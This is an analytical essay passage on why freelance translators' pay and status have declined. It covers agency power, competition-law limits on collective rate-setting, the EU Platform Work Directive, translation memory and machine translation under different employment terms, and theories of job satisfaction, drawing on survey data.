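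Freelance translators lacked the power to raise their prices even when demand was growing, before its recent fall. Moorkens (2020), in *Translation in the neoliberal era*, notes that the number of translators and interpreters in the United States rose from 15,190 in 2000 to 53,150 in 2017. Yet in many regions the average word rate did not keep up with inflation, so many translators may have earned less per word in real terms in 2018 than in the late 1990s.

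### Why agencies can walk away

Moorkens describes a general move towards a "vendor model", in which agencies buy translation from outside suppliers instead of employing translators. Roughly three-quarters of translators are freelancers. An agency has to pay its employees even in a quiet month, so it has a reason to find them work, but it owes a freelancer nothing until it sends the next job. Agencies also base their prices on this model, so an agency that hired staff would have to charge more or accept a lower margin.

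Not all translators freelance by choice. In a survey of over 400 translators by Moorkens and Sharon O'Brien, most of those in their twenties worked directly for a company, while most of those over 30 were freelancers. Some prefer the independence, especially as promotion at an agency often means giving up translation for management. But Moorkens points out that companies outsource most translation, which leaves many translators little choice.

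In the same survey, 31 percent of respondents worked with a single agency. If that agency cuts its rate by 10 percent, they have to accept the cut or risk losing all their agency income, whereas a translator with five equally important clients would risk a fifth. Moorkens gives the example of Lionbridge, which imposed a rate cut on its translators in 2010. Many freelancers also deal with only one person at an agency, and may lose any goodwill they have built up if that person changes jobs.

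Good work gives freelancers little bargaining power if clients can't recognise it. A manufacturer that needs a German manual may have nobody who can tell whether the German is good. When clients cannot judge quality, "price becomes the primary differentiating feature", as the translation scholar Keiran Dunne puts it (quoted in Moorkens).

Lambert and Walker's *Because We're Worth It* (2022) connects this to the low status of translators in the UK. Clients who think translation is simple expect to pay little for it, and the low price then seems to confirm their view. Free machine translation strengthens that impression, because an untrained reader may see little difference between its output and a professional's.

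Lambert and Walker found little evidence that a qualification raises translators' rates, although it could help clients identify good translators. Their data came from a 2020 survey of 1,510 freelancers by the company Inbox Translation. Translators with a postgraduate degree in translation charged between 0.1 and 3.3 pence a word more than those with no degree, depending on the client and type of text, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Typical rates are below 10 pence a word, so a difference of 3.3 pence would be large, which suggests that some groups may have been too small for a reliable comparison.

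Legal protection does not guarantee high status either. Anyone in the UK can work as a translator, whereas Denmark protects the title *translatør*. But Danish translators also told researchers that outsiders did not regard them as experts.

Because anyone can enter the profession and the work can be done online, translators compete with people in countries where living costs are lower, though the target language limits who can compete. A translator into Spanish in Madrid competes with people in Mexico, but a translator into Lithuanian competes mostly with other Lithuanians. Translators into English are especially exposed because many people translate into English as a second language. In *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe*, Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas (2026) found that 10.1 percent of their respondents translated mainly into English, but only 4.2 percent lived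 in the UK. They think many were translating into a language that was not their first, though some could have been native speakers living abroad.

Dividing the work into small tasks increases the number of people who can do each one. Suppose ten translators could handle a batch of app strings, and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing the agency's rate. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If only two people know enough about pumps to translate the manual, the chance that both refuse is 64 percent. This supports the critics' claim that splitting up work weakens translators, but it also suggests that specialists who still get whole documents may be in a much better position.

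### The agencies' side

Agencies complain of price pressure too. Lambert and Walker mention that Semantix, a Swedish agency, pulled out of an $82 million interpreting contract because of it, while the public sector was cutting its spending on translation. A British agency, thebigword, announced that it would raise its prices for customers. Lambert and Walker think clients have the most influence on rates, followed by agencies and then translators.

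Lambert and Walker also cite a 2021 report in which British agencies' margins on translation ranged from 20 to 77 percent and averaged 47.1 percent. They call these profit margins, but margins that large are probably gross margins, from which agencies still have to pay their overheads.

Who absorbs a price cut is a better test of the agencies' complaint. If a client pays 20 cents a word and the agency's gross margin is 38 percent, the figure in the 2025 European survey, the agency keeps 7.6 cents and the freelancer gets 12.4. If the client's price falls to 18 cents and the margin holds steady, as margins did for agencies in that survey, the agency keeps about 6.8 cents and the freelancer gets 11.2. The freelancer therefore bears 62 percent of the cut. But if machine translation has made the freelancer faster, hourly earnings may fall by less or not at all.

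Estimates of the largest agencies' power differ widely. Lambert and Walker cite a figure of 14.5 percent of the industry's revenue for the top 100 companies, while Nikolić and colleagues cite research in which the top ten control 60 percent of the industry. These figures must rest on different definitions of the industry. Even if the lower figure is closer to the truth, a small agency with 200 freelancers can replace any one of them more easily than that freelancer can replace the agency.

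### Why associations cannot set a minimum rate

The ten translators who were offered the app strings could strengthen their position by agreeing not to work for less than 8 cents a word. If they were employees, a trade union could negotiate this for them. But competition law treats each freelancer as a business, and an agreement between businesses to charge a minimum price is price fixing. The agency is allowed to offer all ten the same low rate because it is a single company deciding what to pay.

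Competition law also limits what professional associations can do. In the UK, the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI) requires its members to obey the Competition Act and not to try to control the market. The ITI can explain how to calculate a rate, but if it told members to charge at least 10 pence a word, it could be organising an unlawful agreement.

An association that sets rates for its members can break competition law. In 1997, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, ruled that the International Association of Conference Interpreters (AIIC) had acted illegally by publishing minimum rates that its members had to charge in the United States. AIIC represents some of the best-paid people in the language professions, but their status did not protect the association. Earlier in the 1990s, the commission had investigated the American Translators Association.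 It imposed no penalty, but the association changed its policy on rates.

Lambert and Walker argue that such rulings make it harder for associations to share information about pay. Some translators say that large agencies exploit the ban to push rates down. Yet Britain's Association of Translation Companies has published the average rates that agencies charge, which seems to Lambert and Walker like a double standard.

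But the law probably allows translators' associations to do more than they sometimes have. Finland's association publishes data on rates and runs training on them while complying with the law. ITI members have since supplied the data for Walker, Ivins and Lambert's analysis of British rates. Reporting past rates is different from telling translators what to charge. It helps newcomers recognise a bad offer, though it can't stop others from accepting it.

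### Turning down work and finding better clients

A freelancer can lawfully refuse a low rate alone, but this works best for those who are hard to replace or have other offers. The usual advice is therefore to specialise and find direct clients. The Inbox Translation survey gives median rates that allow a rough comparison of the two:

| Type of text | Agencies, per word | Direct clients, per word | Difference |
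|---|---|---|---|
| General | 6.3p | 9.0p | 43% |
| Specialised | 7.6p | 9.9p | 30% |

Compared with translators who do general texts for agencies, rates are 21 percent higher for those who do specialised texts for agencies and 43 percent higher for those who do general texts for direct clients. These figures compare different people, so a translator who switches might not get the whole increase. Agencies were 2.5 times as likely as direct clients to ask for a lower rate.

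Direct clients take time to find, and their work can be irregular. At these medians, 28 hours of general translation for direct clients pay as much as 40 hours for agencies. The translator gains only if finding clients, checking the work and chasing payment take fewer than 12 extra hours.

The translator and scholar David Jemielity thinks translators are partly to blame for their own low pay. He describes a "poverty cult" in which they distrust business and do not try hard enough to earn more. There is some evidence of poor business practice. Nikolić and colleagues found that two-thirds of audiovisual translators did not allow for administrative work and time off when calculating their rates.

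Moorkens replies that not everyone has the language pair, specialism or opportunity to enter the top of the market, and that some people do not want to. This is persuasive, since advice that helps one translator may not help the profession as a whole. If every translator of general texts took a course in pump technology, the price of translating pump manuals would probably fall.

### Statements, strikes and collective agreements

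Associations often respond with codes and public statements. Only half of the codes of ethics that Lambert sampled mention rates, mostly in vague references to fairness. The French translators' society is more specific, stating that pay should reflect expertise, the difficulty of the text, the research needed and the deadline. Translators can quote such a statement in a negotiation, but the client can ignore it.

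In an article on the website of Audiovisual Translators Europe (AVTE), a federation of national associations, Landes urges translators to organise and to tell each other about their working conditions. "Secrecy ultimately only helps the customers or the large agencies", Landes writes.

Standard contracts are another form of collective help. Under the standard terms of the Netherlands Association of Interpreters and Translators, the translator keeps the copyright in a translation unless the parties have agreed otherwise in writing. This could protect a freelancer whose client never thought about copyright, but it does little for one whose agency sends its own contract and refuses to work with anyone who won't sign.

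A boycott or strike works only if the buyer cannot find enough replacements. In Denmark, protests and strike action targeted low rates and new conditions under an $80 million Ministry of Justice contract. Lambert and Walker see this as encouraging but do not report whether the terms improved. A single large contract at least gives people a common opponent, whereas post-editors spread across 50 agencies would have to dispute each agency's rate separately.

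Translators and interpreters in Washington State who work for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, have achieved more. They are covered by collective bargaining agreements, which Moorkens cites as an example of what freelancers might do elsewhere. Their advantage over most commercial translators is that a public programme is an obvious party to negotiate with and cannot easily move the work abroad.

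British translators can join a branch of Unite, the country's largest trade union, but few have done so. Lambert and Walker therefore look mainly to the professional associations, though these have limited resources and charge for much of their help. Lambert and Walker see some irony in charging translators to learn why their pay is low. In 2022, full membership of the ITI cost £235 a year, and its assessment cost another £389 per language pair.

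Translators could also set up a cooperative, an agency they own together. Cooperatives are not prominent in UK translation, but one could give its members direct contact with clients and a say in how to organise the work. It would still have to pay for sales, software and project management. If an ordinary agency takes 47 percent of a 20-pence rate, the translator gets 10.6 pence. A cooperative that could run on 30 percent would pay 14 pence, but it would need clients who did not simply choose the cheapest supplier.

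### Do organised translators earn more?

The survey by Nikolić and colleagues is one of the few large studies that compare translators inside and outside associations. With AVTE's help, they collected answers from 1,841 audiovisual translators in 23 European countries between June and September 2022, and 1,200 of them completed the whole questionnaire. Almost all were freelancers, and 43.4 percent never worked directly for a broadcaster, producer or other end client.

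The researchers asked respondents to compare their net income, assuming a working week of 35 to 40 hours, with the median wage in their country. Although 69.3 percent had at least a master's degree, 37.6 percent earned less than the median and 24.4 percent earned about the median. Neither education nor years of experience had a statistically significant relationship with income. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that many agencies offer everyone the same rate, which fits the claim that agencies treat translators as interchangeable.

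The type of client made more difference. Thirty percent of those who worked mainly for international clients earned less than the national median, compared with 43.5 percent of those with mainly local clients. People who often worked directly for end clients also tended to earn more, but the association was weak.

Slightly more than half of respondents belonged to a national association of audiovisual translators:

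| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Earned less than the national median wage | 34.3% | 42.5% |
| Earned more than the national median wage | 40.3% | 34.6% |
| Often or always negotiated rates | 23.2% | 19.3% |
| Rarely or never negotiated rates | 41.1% | 41.2% |

Members earned slightly more on average, and the difference was statistically significant. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that membership may encourage translators to negotiate. The last row casts doubt on this, since two in five translators in both groups rarely or never negotiated.

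Joining an association may not in itself raise income. Lambert and Walker quote the translation scholar Anthony Pym's warning that perhaps only better-paid translators can afford to join. That could also explain why association members in the Inbox Translation survey charged an average of 30 percent more than other freelancers. A survey by the French society found that members and non-members were equally satisfied with their turnover.

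In an earlier survey of 429 subtitlers in 39 countries, Nikolić and colleagues report that respondents' conditions varied less in countries with strong associations and unions. This fits the idea that organisation sets minimum conditions for everyone, including non-members. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss part of the benefit. But countries with strong unions also differ from others in many other ways that might explain the finding.

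The national associations are not trade unions and have no mandate to negotiate for their members. The survey also relied partly on AVTE's networks and social media, so dissatisfied translators and association members may be overrepresented. It cannot show what collective bargaining would achieve, because hardly any of these translators seem to have it.

### The EU's exemption for collective agreements

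The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Union competition law to collective agreements* (2022) remove part of the legal obstacle to collective bargaining by "solo self-employed" people, those without employees. The guidelines concern agreements on working conditions that these people negotiate with the companies that buy their services.

According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, EU competition rules do not apply to collective agreements by self-employed people whose situation is comparable to that of workers. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted guidelines on application of EU competition law to collective agreements* explains that this group includes people who provide services to only one company. For other self-employed people, Hogan Lovells adds, the Commission will not enforce the rules where there is a clear imbalance of bargaining power.

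If 30 freelancers worked only for the agency that handles the pump manual, they could use the first route to negotiate a minimum post-editing rate with it. Freelancers with several clients might use the second route if the agency was clearly the stronger party. The second route is less secure, however, because it relies on a promise not to enforce the law rather than an exemption from it.

The Commission's guidelines would not cover an association's list of recommended prices, because nobody has negotiated it with a buyer. They also do not oblige an agency to negotiate, and they do not help the ITI, since the UK had left the EU by the time the Commission adopted them.

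### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) covers a narrower group but gives it more rights. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) write that management by app has spread from food delivery and taxis to other services, including translation.

A company counts as a digital labour platform if it provides a service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, does so at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of the service, and uses automated systems to monitor people or to take or support decisions about them. Nothing in this definition excludes a company that calls itself a translation agency. Courts and national laws will have to settle the difficult cases, but the wording suggests the following:

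| Arrangement | Would the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| A website offers jobs to a translator in Germany and demotes people with low scores | Very probably |
| An agency's software ranks translators in the EU, and a project manager makes the final choice | Probably, because the software supports the decision |
| A project manager emails a translator they know, and no software monitors or ranks anyone | No |
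| A website offers jobs to a translator working in Turkey | No, because the work takes place outside the EU |

Under the directive's best-known rule, the presumption of employment, the law will treat someone as an employee if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Earlier drafts listed specific signs of control, but the final version leaves the criteria largely to member states, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany's plans.

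Many translators may not benefit from the presumption of employment. Someone who chooses their own hours, turns down jobs and works for several platforms looks self-employed, even if the pay is poor. A subtitler who has to use one company's software, accept its timing and finish within three hours has a better case for being an employee. If an authority agrees, collective agreements fall outside competition law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out.

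The rules on automated systems may matter more to translators, because most of these rules also protect the self-employed. Platforms must disclose the main factors their systems consider, how much each one counts and how a person's data or behaviour affects the result. A company that ranks translators by punctuality and quality would therefore have to disclose the weight it gives to each. Translators can also take their ratings and reviews to another platform, so they would no longer have to rebuild their reputation when they move.

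A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. People can ask for an explanation of other decisions that software makes or supports, and the platform must give written reasons if it refuses to pay for work. Platforms may not process data about a person's emotional state or private conversations, or use data to predict whether someone will join in collective bargaining. Platforms' software also may not put undue pressure on people who count as employees, according to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work.

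Two disputes outside translation show why such rules could matter. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that a system used by the delivery company Deliveroo unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers. Simet and Bacciarelli cite both cases and argue that workers should not have to win their rights one lawsuit at a time.

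But only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had adopted the necessary laws by the deadline of 2 December 2026, Haász (2026) reported two days later in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* ("Only four countries met the deadline"). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the requirements. The Czech government published a draft in August, with its main provisions due to take effect in January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*).

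Just before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The EU's Court of Justice can fine those that do not. Until Germany passes a law, a translator in Berlin generally cannot rely on the directive against a private platform. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that trade unions also fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing protections.

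## The same tools under different employment terms

Suppose the pump manufacturer also employs a translator, who gets the same 10,000-word manual as the freelancer, with the same software and stored matches. The freelancer earns €670 instead of €1,000 because of the match discount. The employee earns the usual salary and can take time to check whether "it" in a stored sentence still refers to the filter. If both dislike the work equally, the software is probably the reason, but if only the freelancer does, the employment terms are a better explanation.

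Real comparisons are messier than this, but a few come close.

### Three Canadian workplaces

*Les mémoires de traduction et le rapport au texte* ("Translation memories and the relationship to the text"; LeBlanc, 2014) describes fieldwork in three Canadian workplaces, a mix of government services and private companies. Matthieu LeBlanc, of the Université de Moncton, spent about 100 hours at each between January and March 2012. LeBlanc watched translators at their desks and interviewed about 50 people, most of them translators and revisers. They worked mainly from English into French, and many could remember the job before translation memory arrived.

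All three employers had spent heavily on the software. They ran almost every text through it, even when few stored sentences were likely to match, because each new translation enlarged the memory. Two of them also made translators reuse exact matches without revising them.

Match discounts don't apply to a salaried translator's pay, but an output target can have a similar effect. Suppose an employer expects 1,500 words a day and gives no credit for exact matches. If exact matches make up a quarter of the text, the translator has to get through 2,000 words to meet the target. If the employer also forbids changes to those matches, the translator may have to leave in a sentence that doesn't fit the new text.

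Most of the translators interviewed found translation memory very helpful at times, because it removed repetitive work and let them see colleagues' solutions. But nearly all brought up the division of texts into sentences, often before LeBlanc asked. Some avoided merging sentences for fear of spoiling the alignment in the database. One beginner regretted now being able to translate half a sentence without having read the rest.

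In a later article, LeBlanc concludes that the tool's design unsettled translators less than the business practices that came with it, above all productivity requirements and the forced reuse of old translations. Many translators saw these practices as a radical break with how they had worked before. Satisfaction had fallen at the two workplaces that made translators reuse exact matches without revising them.

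This is good evidence that rules matter, because all three workplaces used the same kind of software. But there were only three, and they may have differed in other ways that affected morale. The complaints about segmentation also suggest that management is not solely to blame, since these translators disliked working one sentence at a time even though they had salaries and colleagues nearby.

LeBlanc's findings also show that a salary does not protect translators from Taylorist rules. Taylor's own workers were employees, after all.

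Sometimes an agency's client imposes the rules. Slator's *Editing Translation Memory Matches in the Localization Industry* describes a class action by language companies against Canada's federal Translation Bureau, one of their biggest clients. The companies claimed that the Bureau had forced them to work from a "flawed and polluted" translation memory. A freelancer working for one of those companies would have been two steps away from anyone who could correct it.

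### Irish translators with and without a salary

In August 2016, Moorkens invited 178 government-accredited Irish-language translators to take part in a survey, and 52 completed the questions on job satisfaction. They included 28 freelancers and eight full-time civil servants. The results appear in Moorkens (2023), in *Comparación del nivel de satisfacción de los traductores independientes vs. asalariados*, a Spanish translation of an article from 2020. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

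| Statement | Freelancers | Civil servants |
|---|---|---|
| My work has a strong purpose | 3.68 | 4.25 |
| My employer's payment terms and conditions are fair | 3.07 | 4.00 |
| I am fairly paid for the work I do | 2.82 | 3.88 |
| I have no job security | 3.18 | 1.75 |
| I enjoy completing a translation | 3.96 | 4.38 |
| I get constructive feedback on my work | 2.68 | 2.75 |

The differences in the first four rows were statistically significant, but with only eight civil servants, the size of each gap is very uncertain. For fair pay, the published averages and standard deviations are compatible with a true gap of about a quarter of a point to nearly two points.

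The groups differed much less on control. When asked whether they lacked control over when, where and how they worked, civil servants averaged 2.75 and self-employed translators 2.65. The self-employed also saw more opportunity to be creative (3.48 compared with 2.88). A salaried post seems to have brought these translators better pay and more security, but no more control over how they worked.

Seven respondents called themselves "self-employed" instead of "freelance", and their answers were often closer to the civil servants'. Their average scores were 4.14 for purpose and 3.57 for fair pay. The survey did not define the two terms, but Moorkens's interpretation is that the freelancers worked for agencies, while the self-employed might also have had direct clients or staff of their own. If so, dependence on agencies may do more harm than the lack of a salary, though seven people are too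 few to establish this.

Attitudes to technology followed a similar pattern. Five of the seven civil servants who commented clearly for or against post-editing were positive, compared with seven of the 20 freelance and self-employed translators. Four of six self-employed translators expected MT to be good for Irish, but only two of 26 freelancers did.

These answers reflect expectations more than experience, since few respondents seemed to use MT and many confused it with translation memory. Respondents' tools also differed. The Irish parliament's in-house translators only started using translation software in January 2018. The survey therefore compares employment terms without holding the technology constant.

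The study also compares different kinds of people. Six of the eight civil servants translated full-time, while 12 of the 28 freelancers translated part-time. Salaried posts can also be hard to get. Moorkens mentions a 2018 recruitment competition in which the EU sought 72 Irish translators and found only 15 suitable candidates. People who pass such a competition might be more confident and better paid under any contract, while some freelancers choose freedom over security and would be unhappy in an office. To separate the effects of the contract from those of the person, researchers would have to follow the same translators as they moved between freelance and salaried work.

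### One memory, two ways of paying

The EU institutions come closer to the comparison with the pump manual. They employ nearly 200 Irish translators and send the overflow through agencies to freelancers, according to *The Art of Translation reduced to Data*, a first-person account by Mac Eoghain, one of those freelancers. The institutions share their translation memories, so a new document may arrive with 45 percent of the text already filled in. The freelancer has to read the filled-in part and make the whole document consistent, but is not paid for that part.

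A freelancer paid 9 cents a word for the 1,100 new words in a 2,000-word document would earn €99 for 2.2 hours of work at 500 words an hour, or €45 an hour. Checking the other 900 words without further pay would take perhaps another half an hour and reduce the hourly rate to about €37. An employee would do the same checking in paid time.

Commission translators also seem to have more freedom in using MT. In September 2015, 70 of them took part in focus groups run by Cadwell and colleagues. They were broadly positive about MT but did not use it for every task, partly because it did not always suit their needs. Moorkens notes that they could work as they wished as long as they kept up their productivity, and that they were better off in this respect than freelancers.

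Some translators were unenthusiastic about MT even when they could choose whether to use it. In *Uses and perceptions of Machine Translation at the European Commission*, Rossi and Chevrot (2019) report on three weeks in the Commission's French-language department and a subsequent survey of translators in all its language departments. They suggest that fear of the technology held back its use. These translators were salaried and faced no post-editing discount, so their fear was a reaction to MT itself or to what they expected managers to do with it.

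Mac Eoghain had less choice. One agency announced that all its German-to-Irish jobs for a major client would become post-editing, at half the rate. Mac Eoghain refused, and soon saw advertisements for a replacement. Mac Eoghain acknowledges that a translator working from English into French would have found it harder to refuse.

### Olohan on technology and power

In a 2017 article on translation technology, Maeve Olohan made the theoretical case for studying the terms on which tools are used. Olohan rejects technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt, and draws on the work of the sociologists Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch. Their best-known example is the bicycle. Athletic young men in the nineteenth century enjoyed the high-wheeled model because it was fast and daring, while many other people thought it was dangerous. The makers'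 choice of whose problems to solve partly determined which design became standard.

Olohan also draws on the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who argues that powerful groups can have their interests built into a design that then looks technically necessary, though less powerful users can sometimes still change it. On this view, understanding how translation software affects translators requires asking who commissioned it, who chose the settings and who can refuse to use it.

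Some business practices are built into the tools, which complicates LeBlanc's contrast between the two. MateCat's "payable words" figure reflects a pricing policy, though it appears on the screen as a fact about the text. Locked segments enforce a rule about who may change what. But these features don't completely determine the terms of employment. Post-editing software works just as well when the client pays by the hour, as most Swiss direct clients do.

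The argument is persuasive about design and prices but weaker on the effects of much better technology, because such technology gives clients the new option of a usable translation for almost nothing, whatever the power relations were when engineers designed the system.

### Cost pressure without word rates

Critics of the emphasis on contracts can argue that cheap, good MT puts every employer under the same pressure. If post-editing is 1.67 times as fast as translation, six salaried translators can do the work of ten. An employer who pays by the month has as much reason to notice this as an agency that pays by the word. Public institutions are a useful test because they do not seek profit and often have a legal duty to translate.

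Canada's Translation Bureau serves federal departments and private clients. To remain financially viable, it plans to reduce its workforce by 339 employees, about a quarter, over five years (Morrison, 2026, *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau*). It intends to do this by not replacing people who retire or resign.

Government-wide cuts may explain some of this. The government is cutting the whole public service by 10 percent by 2029 (Pringle, 2026, *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*). Semah (2026), in *Traduction : défendre l'expertise humaine face aux progrès technologiques*, names budget cuts and economic pressure alongside AI as challenges for Canadian translators. But the Bureau's planned cut is about two and a half times as deep as the cut to the whole public service, so something specific to translation is probably involved.

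AI is the obvious candidate. In June 2026, the government made a translation tool available throughout the public service (Government of Canada, *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service*, 2026). An official who can translate a memo in seconds has less reason to send it to the Bureau. The Bureau's 2025 to 2030 plan predates the tool's full release, though managers may have anticipated it.

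AI also affects the work of those who remain. In December 2026, a union representing hundreds of federal translators complained that growing use of AI in Parliament and government was reducing French translations to "good enough" (Vachon, 2026, *Fédéral*). These translators are salaried, so word rates cannot explain a fall in quality. However, the union has an interest in stressing the damage. It complained less than two months after unions and opposition politicians had denounced the cuts on the eve of collective bargaining (Rebei, 2026, *« Le français en paye le prix »*, "French is paying the price").

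The Canadian case supports the argument about cost pressure, but the contract still affects who bears the loss and how quickly. Attrition lets the Bureau's current translators keep their jobs, so the loss falls on people it would otherwise have hired. Freelancers can lose their work overnight. Mac Eoghain heard from a Spanish translator that colleagues on external contracts for the Commission had received curt emails saying that its MT system, eTranslation, had replaced them. This account is second-hand, but nothing in a typical freelance arrangement would prevent such dismissals.

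Demand can also outweigh the pressure for a while. When Irish became a full working language of the EU in 2022, the volume of documents to translate rose sharply and a backlog formed, so the institutions needed both employees and freelancers. Canada also has a legal duty to publish in two languages, but that duty does not require human translators, and the country is still shrinking its Translation Bureau.

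### Sustainable work systems

Moorkens proposes redesigning the work to make it sustainable. In management theory, a sustainable work system maintains or develops people's skills, health and working relationships instead of using them up. This idea underlies Moorkens's call for translation companies to put long-term returns first. *The Good Life?*, a recent article on UK freelancers, observes that research on sustainability in translation has so far concentrated on technology and automation. Many of the changes Moorkens's proposal implies would leave the technology as it is.

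The agency could test the machine draft of the pump manual before setting the rate, and pay for time spent reading stored matches. It could send the freelancer the whole manual and let them discard a bad draft. It could also pass on the reviser's comments, which would take almost no effort. In the Irish survey, both freelancers and civil servants tended to disagree that they received constructive feedback.

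The long-term argument is harder to make for better match rates. Suppose the agency raises the rate for exact matches from 10 to 25 percent of the full rate, and for fuzzy matches from 50 to 60 percent. The freelancer then earns €730 for the manual instead of €670. If replacing an experienced translator costs the agency €400 in staff time and extra revision, the extra €60 must prevent a departure about once every seven jobs to pay for itself. It might do so with a pump specialist who has other offers, but this is unlikely with someone the agency can replace in an afternoon, unless better pay also reduces costly mistakes.

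Translators can adopt some of these principles themselves. Mac Eoghain also belongs to Guerrilla Media Collective, a cooperative that has a translator and an editor work together on each text and pays members for administration as well as translation. It refuses to use computer-assisted translation tools, so it differs from conventional agencies in both its technology and its employment terms. Its clients accept higher prices, but Mac Eoghain says the cooperative keenly feels the competition from those agencies.

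Public institutions have more room to act, because they write the contracts agencies compete for. The EU could require every bidder to pay freelancers for checking the 45 percent of a document that the translation memory has filled in. No agency could then undercut the others by leaving that work unpaid, although the institutions would probably pay more for each translation.

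## What the changes do to professional identity and the meaning of the work

A freelancer might still find it dull to check stored segments, even if the agency paid properly for the time. Another might enjoy translating the pump manual and earn too little from it. Discussions of translators' morale often run together four things that can change separately:

- Satisfaction with pay is how translators feel about what they earn.
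- Satisfaction with the work is how they feel about the activity itself, such as finding the right German for an awkward English sentence.
- Social status is the standing that other people give translators. Researchers usually ask translators about it, so they learn what translators believe other people think.
- Professional identity is translators' own sense of what their work is, what skill it takes and what standing it gives them. It can survive low status if translators think the public is wrong about them.

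A higher word rate would improve the first of these and might leave the other three as they were.

### Herzberg's two kinds of condition

In the 1950s, Frederick Herzberg and colleagues asked about 200 engineers and accountants in Pittsburgh to describe times they had felt exceptionally good or bad about their jobs. The good times mostly involved achievement, recognition, responsibility, promotion or the work itself, while the bad times mostly involved company policy, supervision, pay or working conditions.

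Herzberg concluded that satisfaction and dissatisfaction are not opposite ends of one scale. He called pay and the other causes of bad times at work "hygiene factors", because hygiene prevents illness without making anyone fit. He called the causes of good times "motivators".

Moorkens uses ideas like these about job satisfaction to assess workflows that split translation into small tasks. In a later chapter, Moorkens and colleagues list what workers need for motivation, including meaningful and challenging work, responsibility, and a sense that they matter to an organisation, and argue that repetitive jobs on fragments of text meet none of these needs. Someone who translates the whole pump manual can take pride in a finished document, and the manufacturer may ask for them again, whereas a translator given twelve strings from an app may never find out whether the translations worked. On Herzberg's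 theory, a higher rate for the strings would reduce complaints but would not make the job more interesting.

Psychologists have long criticised Herzberg's method. People tend to credit themselves when things go well and blame their circumstances when things go badly, which could produce the same two lists. Pay can also be a form of recognition. A translator with 20 years' experience may take a 40 percent discount as a judgement on their skill as well as a loss of income.

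### Sakamoto on post-editing as a demotion

*Why do many translators resist post-editing?* (Sakamoto, 2019) gives pay and status a larger role. It draws on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described social life as a set of "fields" in which people compete for position. They compete using several kinds of "capital", including economic capital (money), cultural capital (such as education and skill) and symbolic capital (prestige). Their upbringing and experience give them a "habitus", a set of habits and expectations suited to the position they are used to.

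If the field changes, people's capital may no longer fit their position. Bourdieu called this "hysteresis", or the Don Quixote effect, after the fictional knight who lives by the code of a vanished age. People in this situation feel unsettled, anxious and sometimes resentful, often without knowing why.

Sakamoto argues that translators who take on post-editing receive less money and respect for the same knowledge. They have spent years learning languages and specialist subjects, and then move into a role where companies care more about speed and savings. On this account, they resist the loss of position more than the software.

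In June 2016, Sakamoto and colleagues held focus groups with 16 project managers from 15 British translation companies. One manager defined a "normal translator" as an experienced person who is "paid to complete a document from beginning to the end". The managers expected their freelancers to find post-editing boring and badly paid, and worried that skilled people would leave. Sakamoto also examined 155 company websites. Thirty-seven seemed to offer post-editing, and another 39 criticized machine translation.

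Two companies gave more detailed instructions in their training manuals. They told post-editors to read the source before the draft and specified which kinds of mistake to leave alone. One suggested looking at a machine-translated segment for no more than two seconds when deciding what to fix. To read the 21-word draft of the pump instruction about dry running in two seconds, a post-editor would have to read at 630 words a minute, more than twice the normal speed of silent reading. Sakamoto calls the manuals a "cognitive and intellectual straightjacket". The instructions are close to what Taylor wanted from his planning office, though two manuals cannot show how common they are or whether anyone followed them.

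The theory has some weaknesses. Sakamoto did not ask translators why they resisted, and only one of the 16 managers said their company offered post-editing. Sakamoto also describes post-editors as rich in economic capital because they save companies money. But Bourdieu's economic capital is wealth that people own, and the company or its client keeps most of the savings. The post-editor seems simply to lose capital, which makes resistance even easier to understand.

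Sakamoto predicts that if post-editing paid more per hour than translation, as a 2013 proposal recommended, translators would move sideways instead of down and would resist less. Herzberg's theory also predicts fewer complaints, but translators who found post-editing dull would presumably still find it dull. An agency could test this by raising its post-editing rate and asking its freelancers separately about the pay and the task.

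### What British freelancers say

The fullest recent evidence on pay and fulfilment comes from Penet and colleagues, who surveyed members of two British professional associations in October 2023. They analysed answers from 216 freelancers living in the UK, who on average were 50 years old and had worked in translation for 16 years.

The median freelancer had revenue of £32,812 and profit of £28,125, both adjusted to a 37.5-hour working week. Median UK salaries were £45,000 for people with a postgraduate degree, £40,000 for other graduates and £29,500 for people without a degree. Seventy percent of the translators had a postgraduate qualification, so most earned far less than people with similar qualifications.

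Their answers differed sharply from one question to the next:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Are you satisfied with your income? | 57% dissatisfied, 27% satisfied |
| Do you find your work fulfilling? | 69% very or somewhat fulfilling |
| Are you satisfied with your working conditions? | 53% satisfied, 29% dissatisfied |
| Does the public see translators as important? | 6% important or very important |
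| Would you recommend translation as a career? | 48% unlikely, 27% likely |

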